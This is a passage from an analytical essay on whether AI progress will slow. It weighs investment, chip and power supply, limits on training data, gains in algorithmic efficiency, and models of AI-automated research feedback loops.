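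Events in the autumn cast more doubt on that conclusion. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reported that Alphabet's shares had their worst day ever in late October, falling almost 13% even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. On 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4% after midterm voters backed limits on data centers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, linked falls in the shares of chip and networking equipment suppliers to the same votes. Later that month the Nasdaq lost 10% in a week, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, interprets that fall as a judgment of how companies finance AI rather than of the technology. Yields on ten-year US government bonds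 were near 5%, and the Federal Reserve was still raising interest rates. A leadership crisis at Nvidia also explains part of the fall. Anthropic still completed the largest stock-market flotation ever.

Share prices affect computing power only if companies change their plans, and at the end of October those plans were still growing. Fitzgerald counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier. They plan to spend a total of $720–740 billion in 2026. They promised growth in 2027 without giving figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

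Spending of a trillion dollars would be a record, but it would be only about 37% more than in 2026, which is half the recent rate of growth. With hardware performance per dollar improving 1.35- to 1.4-fold a year, purchases of new computing power would grow only about 1.9-fold. But early estimates have been far too low before. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus for 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July.

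Longer-term forecasts look even more like a plateau. Croucher cites the European Central Bank, which cites forecasts that the biggest US technology companies could invest about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030. If that total covers 2026 to 2030, subtracting $730 billion for 2026 and $1 trillion for 2027 leaves an average of about $1.25 trillion a year for the last three years, only about 25% more than in 2027.

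Epoch estimates that US investment in data centers, computing hardware and networking doubled from 0.7% of GDP to 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026. Worldwide AI investment is approaching the equivalent of 3% of US GDP. Both shares could still rise, but two more doublings would take the worldwide figure to 12% of US GDP, and few investors would fund that without correspondingly large revenues.

### Chips, electricity and building time

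So far, supply has constrained AI computing power more than demand has. Epoch reported in May that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% during the year, whereas it should be falling if demand were levelling off. Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply, and the company cut its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

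People disagree about what holds supply back. The Information, a technology news site, says capital is the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that data center demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. It puts the total investment required at up to nearly $7 trillion. The blogger Alderson thinks that most delays come from shortages of power, memory, chips and construction workers, and that more money wouldn't solve them. The price of one type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025.

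In 2024 the tightest constraints on chip production were advanced packaging, which joins chips and memory into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. AI chips then used only a small part of the most advanced chip-making capacity, so their designers could increase production by taking capacity from phones and other products. Once AI uses most of that capacity, production can grow only as fast as manufacturers build new factories.

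Electricity is more of a local problem than a national one. The US generated an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023, while its largest AI sites each draw about one gigawatt. But a company has to get enough power to a particular site, and only about 27 US power plants have a capacity above 2.5 gigawatts. Long-term contracts probably already commit much of their output. When Amazon arranged to take 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to cap the amount at 300 megawatts, arguing that the deal didn't cover a fair share of grid costs.

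The trend in the size of the largest site can't last long. If the largest site starts at the 1.1 gigawatts of Amazon's New Carlisle campus and doubles every ten months, in a little over two years it would need more power than the largest US power plant, the 6.8-gigawatt Grand Coulee dam, can produce. In a little over seven years, it would use as much electricity as the whole country generated in 2023.

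Lead times delay the effect of any change in spending. The largest AI data centers have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. New large-scale gas or solar power takes three to five years from the decision to build, and the most recent US power stations above 3 gigawatts took about five. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026. So if investors lost confidence this winter, the effect on total computing power might not be obvious until 2028.

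### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. The study asked what was technically feasible and did not try to predict whether anyone would pay for it. For each possible limit, it estimated the largest training run that the limit would allow:

| Limit | Supply available by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
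| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1×10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips for training | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 1×10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Latency | | 3×10^30 to 1×10^32 |

Latency limits how fast a model can be trained, because training is a long sequence of steps and each step takes some minimum time however many chips a developer uses. Epoch concluded that a training run of about 2×10^29 FLOP, around 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to become the limiting factor first, followed by chips.

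The study estimated the power requirement by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP would take 5,000 times as much computation. But the study projected that hardware would become four times more efficient, lower-precision arithmetic would double efficiency again, and runs would last three times longer. Together these changes cut the power requirement 24-fold, to roughly 200 times Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts.

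Two years later, the largest campus has already passed 1 gigawatt, the bottom of the forecast range for 2030. Epoch's central calculation was that all US AI data centers together would have about 30 gigawatts by 2030. Outside forecasts now put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, though some of that capacity may be abroad.

The largest known training runs are behind the growth trend. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4's roughly 2×10^25 FLOP would put the leading run near 4×10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, about eight times the largest run Epoch knows of. Labs may be keeping larger runs secret, or they may be using more of their chips to serve customers and run experiments. If no larger run exists, reaching 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030 will take growth of about 4.5-fold a year, faster than the trend the study extrapolated.

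The chips for such a run also have to be in one place, or in several well-connected places. The study matched 100 million H100 equivalents to a run of 9×10^29 FLOP, so a run of 2×10^29 FLOP would need about 22 million. The largest planned site on Epoch AI's June 2026 list was Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million due by January 2028. If the trend since 2024 continued, the largest site would have a little over 5 million by then. Companies may yet announce larger sites, and they still have some time to build them, so this shortfall from the trend is only weak evidence of a slowdown.

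### If budgets stop growing

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, worked out what happens when spending on a single training system reaches its limit. He started from the largest systems and their approximate costs:

| Year | Training system | Cost | Possible pretraining run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips | | 2×10^25 |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | $4–5 billion | 3×10^26 |
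| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | $22–28 billion | 4×10^27 |
| 2028 | extrapolated | $140 billion | 5×10^28 |
| 2030 | extrapolated | $770 billion | |

From 2022 to 2026, the computing power of these systems grows about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. Their cost grows about 2.35-fold a year, and most of the remaining growth comes from getting more computing power per dollar. Nesov thought that spending $140 billion in 2028 was borderline plausible, but that nobody would spend $770 billion in 2030 unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

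If the budget stays at $140 billion, compute can grow only as fast as hardware improves, which he puts at 1.4-fold a year. Compute would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. At 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years (log 2,000 / log 1.4) and end around 2050. At 1.5-fold a year, it would take about 19 years.

His figure for 2026 has held up well. It corresponds to about 1.1 million H100 equivalents at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and in its June list Epoch expected that site to reach 1 million in November 2026. His 2028 system would need about 15 million, four times as many as Hyperion, so it would have to combine several sites or arrive later.

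A plateau in 2028 would delay Epoch's 2030 scale by about two years. Growing 1.4-fold a year from 5×10^28 FLOP, the largest training run would reach 2×10^29 FLOP in about 2032. Larger runs would be delayed longer, and one 100 times bigger than that would take nearly 14 more years.

Growth in the world's total computing power would also slow gradually, because companies would still be adding chips every year. Suppose purchases of computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year, spending then freezes, and nobody retires old chips. The stock would grow about 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third and fourth, eventually slowing to 1.4-fold. Labs' computing power could keep growing a little faster than that if they took a larger share of the stock. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* similarly argues that there is no reason to expect a "wall"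 in 2029 even if growth in the leading labs' compute slows.

### What could raise the ceiling

Cheaper chips would help, but the gain would mostly be a one-time one. Commenters on Nesov's post pointed out that Nvidia's profit margins make up a large part of the cost of a training system and might shrink if demand stopped growing. Nesov replied that removing the whole margin, perhaps 60% of the total cost, would save less than three of the 22 years. Another commenter modelled the slowdown from the supply side, with chip production growing 1.3-fold a year and each chip improving 1.2-fold. The combined growth of about 1.56-fold a year cuts the 22 years to 17. The commenter wasn't sure that production could keep growing that fast for decades, and Nesov doubted that a larger supply of chips would help much if cost was the limit.

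Revenue could matter more, since Nesov's plateau depends on AI falling short commercially. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has been growing fourfold a year, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If revenue kept growing at anything like its recent pace, a $140 billion training system would look affordable. But revenue is still far too low to justify the whole build-out. The two labs' combined annualised revenue in the spring was about a tenth of the four largest cloud companies' planned capital spending for the year, although those companies also use AI in their own products and rent chips to many other customers.

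Epoch calculates that once the leading labs can no longer take a larger share, fourfold annual growth in their compute would require worldwide AI investment to more than double every year, from about $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion by 2030. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. That could happen, but AI would have to become capable enough to do it with the compute available before the slowdown. Much of the transformation that forecasters expect the compute trend to produce would therefore have to happen before the trend could continue into the 2030s.

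## Training data: a finite stock of human text and its substitutes

A developer with more compute can train a bigger model, train on more text, or do both. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens. The model's prediction error, L, roughly follows this scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no amount of training removes, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The second term is the error added by having too small a model, and the third is the error added by having too little text. Researchers fit the constants to measurements. If the model grows but the amount of text doesn't, the third term stays the same, and eventually extra compute barely reduces the error.

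For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They tested the rule with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as their earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb as 20 tokens per parameter. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, substituting N = D/20 into the compute formula C = 6ND gives D = √(20C/6).

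The text needed therefore grows with the square root of compute. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens. A run of 10^28 FLOP, with a hundred times the compute, needs about 180 trillion tokens for a model ten times as large.

| Scale of run | Compute, in FLOP | Text needed, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, the largest known | 5×10^26 | 41 trillion |
| Nesov's system for 2028 | 5×10^28 | 410 trillion |
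| Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 | 2×10^29 | 820 trillion |

If compute grows fivefold a year, training text has to grow about 2.2-fold, but the supply of web text grows only about 3% a year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?*, which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI published in 2022 and thoroughly revised in 2024. They started with Google's index, which they estimated at about 250 billion pages, with a range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they got a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens.

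They then assumed that only 10% to 40% of the text left after removing duplicates was good enough to train on, and multiplied the remainder by up to five because training on the same text more than once can be useful. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, according to the 2024 summary by Villalobos and colleagues. They expected models to use all of it by 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

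The 2028 run would take about 5×10^28 FLOP, the same as Nesov's system for that year. He expects budgets to stop growing after that, so text and money would run short at about the same time. The effects of the two shortages would partly overlap, because slower growth in compute would also slow growth in the demand for text. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year after 2028, the demand for text would grow only 18% a year.

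In November 2022, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues) predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026, most likely in 2024. It estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, half from the web and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could outperform those curated sources, and that repeating text did little harm. The new estimate of the stock was 30 times larger, but it delayed the expected date by only four years because datasets were growing about 2.4-fold a year.

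Whether text has run out at the end of 2026 depends on how much developers "overtrain", which the labs keep secret. Overtraining means training a smaller model on more text than the compute-optimal rule recommends, and developers often do it because a smaller model is cheaper to run. With 100 times as many tokens per parameter, the same compute uses ten times as much text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the stock would last until 2027 if developers overtrained fivefold, but only until 2025 if they overtrained 100-fold. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimate that leading models are overtrained by up to 100-fold. A run using as much compute as Grok 4's, if it were all pretraining, would need about 90 trillion tokens at fivefold overtraining and 410 trillion at 100-fold, which is more than the whole estimated stock.

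Demand has also grown less than the forecast assumed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 broke the pattern of each GPT model being about 100 times larger than the last. Continuing the pattern would have taken 10^27 FLOP of pretraining.

Good text is already scarce, though. One widely used collection keeps only 3.8 trillion tokens of a 240-trillion-token web scrape, while a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens. *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, reports that AI companies have been buying used books in orders of up to a million copies. A million books of 100,000 words each come to about 125 billion tokens, or 0.04% of the estimated stock, so the companies must be buying them for quality.

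### Making the same text go further

The simplest response to a shortage is to repeat the text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out what repeated text is worth. When a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, its error was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion. They fitted this formula, where U is the amount of unique text and R is the number of passes after the first:

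effective text = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

Training on the same text four times is equivalent to having about 3.7 times as much unique text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to about 10.5 times as much, and unlimited passes to 16 times. Since the text needed grows with the square root of compute, a fourfold gain in text supports 16 times the compute, which is less than two years of growth if compute grows fivefold a year. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes a similar gain from repetition, so repetition can't extend the 2028 date by another two years.

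Later experiments suggest that repetition works less well for the models that matter most here:

- Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that too many passes make a model worse, because it memorises its training text, and that larger models suffer sooner. Stronger weight decay, a setting that discourages memorising, reduced the damage by about 70%.
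- Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, tested mixture-of-experts models, a now dominant design that uses only some of its parameters for each token. These models got noticeably worse at four passes, while ordinary ones held out until eight.
- Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted a formula in which the value of repetition falls as models grow. For a trillion-parameter model with 20 tokens per parameter, it implies that unlimited repetition is worth only about 20% more text. But their largest model had 600 million parameters, so this is a very long extrapolation.

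Better training methods can also get more out of each token. Kim and colleagues used far more weight decay than usual and averaged the predictions of many separately trained models. They estimate that, with unlimited compute, this recipe needs about a fifth as much text as the standard one. They worked mainly with 200 million tokens, but their scaling laws predict that the reduction will persist with more.

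Developers could also filter out less text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that large enough models, trained for long enough, do better on raw web text than on any of five filtered versions. Some models also benefited from extra documents with shuffled words. The researchers estimate that the full 240-trillion-token scrape would start to beat a standard filtered version at around 10^30 FLOP. That is five times the compute of the training run Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, so this gain would probably come too late to prevent a shortage around 2028.

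If all of this failed, developers could still enlarge their models while holding the text fixed. A simple calculation by Villalobos and colleagues suggests that this would eventually improve models as much as a further 100-fold increase in compute would with plentiful text, after which progress would level off. Running out of text would therefore make each improvement require more compute for some time before progress in pretraining stopped.

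### Other media, private text and paid writers

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and its videos to 1,350 trillion, counting each image or second of video as 30 tokens. Even if a language model learned as much from these as from text, they would multiply the raw stock about fourfold, which is again less than two years of growth. Genomics and other sciences produce far more data, but nobody has shown that a large part of it helps a language model.

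Social media platforms and messaging apps also hold private text, roughly a quadrillion tokens each, and training on it as well as the public web would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. The gain would be smaller in practice because using private messages would seriously breach privacy, much of the writing is poor, and competing companies own different parts of it.

Paying people to write enough new text would be extremely expensive. If 10 million people typed for eight hours every day, they would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Paying experts for small amounts of specialised data is more practical and has become a substantial business. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) reports that Snorkel AI, which sells training data built on experts' standards, is now worth more than $3.5 billion.

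### Text written by models

Models can already write plenty of text, but it is unclear whether another model would learn anything from it. In 2024, OpenAI's systems reportedly produced about 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year.

Training repeatedly on model output can make models worse. A model's output contains fewer rare facts and unusual phrasings than the human text it learned from, and the output of a new model trained on it contains fewer still. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments by Shumailov and colleagues in which text became more uniform and less realistic with each round, an effect now known as model collapse. Other experiments found diminishing or negative returns. Keeping human text in the mixture and making the generated text more varied both reduce the damage, so these results are stronger evidence against careless recycling than against using generated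 text in general.

Developers can also have a model rewrite existing documents, for example as questions and answers. Qin and colleagues cite a study in which rephrasing web pages made pretraining about three times faster, and another in which a mixture with about 30% rephrased text made it five to ten times faster. In their own experiments, the benefit levelled off as they added paraphrases, and did so sooner in larger models. Their formula predicts that paraphrasing does little for models above 7 billion parameters, which would make it of little use for leading models. But 7 billion parameters is more than ten times the size of any model they trained, and their paraphrases came from a model with only 1.7 billion parameters. A stronger model might add explanations and connections that the original text lacks.

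Patel and Han say that labs obviously use generated text widely, but they leave open whether it can expand a dataset without hurting performance. In their small-scale tests, improvements in data between 2019 and 2025 made pretraining 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for improvements in the models. If generated text adds little, they expect this main source of pretraining progress to stall. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic and predicts that generated text and other media together will be enough for the largest runs of 2030.

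### Tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning can make training data without any human examples. A developer supplies problems and a way to check the answers. The model can make thousands of attempts at one problem, and it can move on to harder problems as it improves.

This works best in mathematics, programming and games, where checking is easy and reliable. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games only by playing against itself, and its AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems only from computer-generated examples. But the supply of useful tasks is limited too. A model learns little from problems it always or never solves, so developers need a steady supply of problems at the right difficulty. Nobody has an estimate of the stock of such tasks comparable to the one for text. Each attempt also uses compute, so the method eases the shortage of text but increases demand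 for chips.

Villalobos and colleagues were unsure whether the gains would carry over to work that is hard to check. That uncertainty matters more to the saturation objection than the number of available maths problems does.

### Does imitation stop at human ability?

Hartmann's case for a ceiling near present human knowledge rests on the fact that models learn from human writing. As an argument about pretraining alone, this is weaker than it sounds, because the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level. For example, a scientist may spend a year on an experiment before writing down the result, and a model trained on the paper has to predict that result from the preceding paragraphs. Doing so reliably would take more skill than the scientist had. In practice a model may still stop well short of that, because such results are extremely hard to predict and make up a tiny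 part of the text.

AlphaZero is a clearer counterexample. It trained without human games, so human skill could not limit it, and it became far stronger than any human player. A model that starts from human text and then trains on checked answers can improve in the same way, by reinforcing methods that no person has written down.

Hartmann's point about slow experiments is stronger. A model can't learn from text the result of an experiment nobody has run, unless the result follows from things already known. An AI can quickly propose many drugs, but finding out which of them help patients takes years. Villalobos and colleagues accept that text has this limit, and think models will probably need to learn from real-world interaction to surpass human knowledge of the world.

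In medicine, engineering and business, answers can be checked against real-world results, but doing so is slow and very expensive. In much of law, politics and literature, experts disagree about what a correct answer would be, so training against their judgments could again limit models to human-level performance. Long projects are hard to check in any field. *Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years*, a forum post, argues that there is too little suitable data to train models to reason reliably over projects that last months.

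AI research is easier to check than most other work. A researcher can change a training method and measure the prediction error, although a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* builds on this to argue that AI systems could first become superhuman at AI research and then invent a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. With that algorithm, it argues, developers could gather the data for other jobs within months. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* replies that such accounts understate difficulties that would make progress significantly slower than the fastest forecasts.

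Such an algorithm would have to close a very large gap. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 270 million tokens by age 20, while Llama 3 trained on more than 50,000 times as many. The head start from evolution that Hartmann mentions may explain part of the gap, as may the fact that people also learn by seeing and doing. Kim and colleagues' fivefold saving closes very little of it, and nobody knows how soon researchers, human or artificial, could close the rest.

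## Algorithmic efficiency and AI that does AI research

Algorithmic efficiency is the input whose ceiling is hardest to estimate. An algorithm that learned as much from each sentence as a person does would be a huge gain. It is also the input that AI systems are best placed to improve themselves, because the work takes thinking, programming and experiments. An objector therefore has to argue both that human researchers will run short of improvements and that AI systems doing the same work would too.

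### How researchers measure it

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate how an AI company could calculate its yearly gain in efficiency. The company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3×10^25 FLOP in 2026. The scaling curve for its 2025 methods shows that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so its methods have become about 3.3 times more efficient in a year.

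Outsiders have to estimate algorithmic progress from published results. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which the same parameters and data give a lower prediction error in later years. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction per year (interval 1.8 to 5.3), the source of the often-quoted "threefold".

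In December 2025 Ho and another group of colleagues published *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which puts many benchmarks on one scale so that researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same one. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Davidson has since mentioned rumours of tenfold gains inside companies, and guesses that the companies calculate them in the way described above.

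| Estimate | Performance measure | Growth per year | Time for compute needed to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Error at predicting text | about 3-fold | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scale | about 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Rumours that Davidson mentions, 2026 | Probably companies' own scaling curves | 10-fold | 3.6 months |

The rising figures don't show that research has accelerated, because the performance measure changed each time. Error at predicting text mostly reflects pretraining, while benchmark scores also reflect reinforcement learning and everything else developers do after pretraining.

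Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on which models are compared. If the first model to reach a given level of performance used far more compute than necessary, the next model to match it will look very efficient by comparison. A model trained on a larger model's answers, a practice known as distillation, also looks more efficient than it is, because its training compute is counted without the larger model's.

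### Kaplan's disclosure

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published rare first-hand evidence on how much each input contributes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026. Kaplan released the company's pretraining loss curve and wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), cites a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

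GPT-4 took roughly 2×10^25 FLOP in 2023, so a model trained on just under 10^26 FLOP used at most five times as much. If training compute had grown fivefold a year since GPT-4, it would have reached 2.5×10^27 FLOP by 2026, at least 25 times what these models used. Efficiency growing sixfold a year would have risen 216-fold over the same three years. Together, the two gains multiply effective compute by about a thousand, or three orders of magnitude in three years. This matches the pace Aschenbrenner extrapolated, but algorithms contribute more than three-quarters of the gain on a logarithmic scale, compared with half in his extrapolation.

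Gains in algorithmic efficiency badly weaken an objection that concerns only training compute. If the largest training runs never grew again but efficiency kept rising sixfold a year, effective compute would still grow by almost 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, compared with one on the original trend. Smaller training runs also need less text, which eases the data shortage.

Kaplan's disclosure covers most of the models, and Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that its wording leaves open whether the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, used more. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a chip shortage could slow algorithmic progress even if it never limited a final training run.

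### Reasons to expect fewer gains

Much of the measured progress may come from a few one-time changes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold rise in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the period's main innovations, and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another tenfold, bringing the total to under 100-fold, or at most 1.5-fold a year.

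They then repeated some of the comparisons at several scales and found that the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM design grew with compute. After extrapolating that advantage to the largest training runs, they could account for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain, most of it from the switch to the Transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay that draws on their work, adds another change, the 2022 adoption of Chinchilla's balance between model size and training text, which was a correction developers could make only once.

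If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the improvement in algorithmic efficiency came from growing compute, which increased the Transformer's advantage each year without any new invention. That part would stop when compute stopped growing. A forecaster who assumes that compute will level off but algorithmic efficiency will keep improving at its old rate would therefore be too optimistic.

Some small-scale evidence is more favorable. Patel and Han's tests found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models between 2019 and 2025, which multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Another forum contribution, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, credits Muon, a recent method of adjusting a model's parameters during training, with roughly doubling efficiency by itself. It also reports that the Gopher models of 2021 matched the scores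 of the Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models of 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, with roughly a tenth of the compute. No algorithm in the Gopher paper obviously explains the difference.

That is good evidence that a laboratory can become ten times more efficient through many unglamorous choices about data and settings, which a list of famous inventions would miss. But it does little to show progress over time, since the most efficient of the three was the oldest.

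#### Experiments need chips

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to combine the two things that research needs:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Ten times as much labour with the same chips makes progress only 3.5 times faster (10^0.55), because researchers have to wait for results. The exponents are a guess, but some dependence on compute is hard to avoid, especially if the benefits of the best ideas appear only at large scale. Tests on small models would then miss those ideas or rank them wrongly.

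By the same formula, a slowdown in chips would make the rate of software progress rise more slowly. Fourfold annual growth in research compute raises that rate 1.9-fold a year. If research compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, the rate at which Nesov expects hardware to improve, it would raise the rate of software progress 1.16-fold a year. The objection about compute therefore still has some force even where training runs are small, but the slowdown would act through the pace of research and take longer to show.

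#### Ideas get harder to find

Economists have measured diminishing returns to research in many fields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares growth in research effort with growth in what it produced. Its best-known case is Moore's law. The density of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper also found that research productivity declined in crops, medicine and the economy as a whole.

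AI research has probably behaved similarly. Algorithmic efficiency has grown fairly steadily while laboratories have hired many more people and bought far more chips, so steady growth has required rapidly rising effort. If hiring and chip purchases slowed, efficiency growth would slow too, unless something else supplied the effort.

### When AI supplies the effort

Economists and forecasters usually describe diminishing returns with r, the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency is then proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power r. With r = 1, doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency. A lower r means steeper diminishing returns.

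Ideas can get much harder to find while r stays well above 1. In Bloom and colleagues' data, chip density doubled about 21 times between the early 1970s and 2014, while research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. Cumulative effort grows at the same rate as yearly effort when growth is steady, so r for chips was about 5. For the US economy as a whole, the same paper's figures imply an r of about a third. The paper shows that research has diminishing returns, but it doesn't settle what happens with AI, because the feedback loop depends on how steeply those returns diminish.

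Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of chips is fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI research as before. But the next doubling of efficiency also needs more research than the last one, by a factor of 2^(1/r):

- If r = 0.7, the next doubling needs 2.7 times as much research. With twice the workforce, it takes 2.7/2, or about 1.35 times as long.
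- If r = 1.3, the next doubling needs only 1.7 times as much. With twice the workforce, it takes about 0.85 times as long.

The same ratio applies at every doubling, so the difference compounds. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones take this long:

| Doubling of efficiency | Months it takes, r = 0.7 | Months it takes, r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 | 6 |
| 2nd | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| 3rd | 10.9 | 4.4 |
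| 5th | 19.7 | 3.2 |
| 10th | 87 | 1.4 |
| Total for all ten | 26.7 years | 2.7 years |

With r = 0.7, progress never stops, but by the tenth doubling it has slowed from fourfold a year to 10% a year. With r = 1.3, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in the first 3.4 years, which is impossible. As researchers approach the best possible algorithms, r must fall below 1 and progress must slow, so even a successful intelligence explosion is the steep part of an S-curve. People who expect an explosion and those who object disagree about how many doublings will happen before the slowdown.

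Davidson also puts the threshold at r = 1. In his illustration, curves with r above 1 shoot upwards within five to eight months of full automation, while those with r below 1 grow slowly, which he calls a fizzle.

#### The threshold is not always 1

The calculation assumes that doubling efficiency doubles useful research effort. When each doubling of efficiency actually produces p doublings of useful research effort, the loop accelerates only if r × p is greater than 1.

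On Greenblatt's exponents, doubling the AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips for experiments gives p = 0.55. For the loop to sustain itself, r would then have to exceed 1.8, so a loop with r = 1.3 would fade. A large number of AI researchers may also get in one another's way. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that running many agents in parallel mostly makes work faster, and that its benefit on harder problems shrinks very quickly and may level off. Naam admits that experimental data are limited, and his comparison extrapolates from small groups of agents to a billion.

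Other effects raise p. A gain in training efficiency lets a company make a smarter model with the same chips, as well as run more copies, and smarter AI researchers waste fewer experiments. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that some experiments need. Nobody has measured the net effect on p.

#### Estimating r

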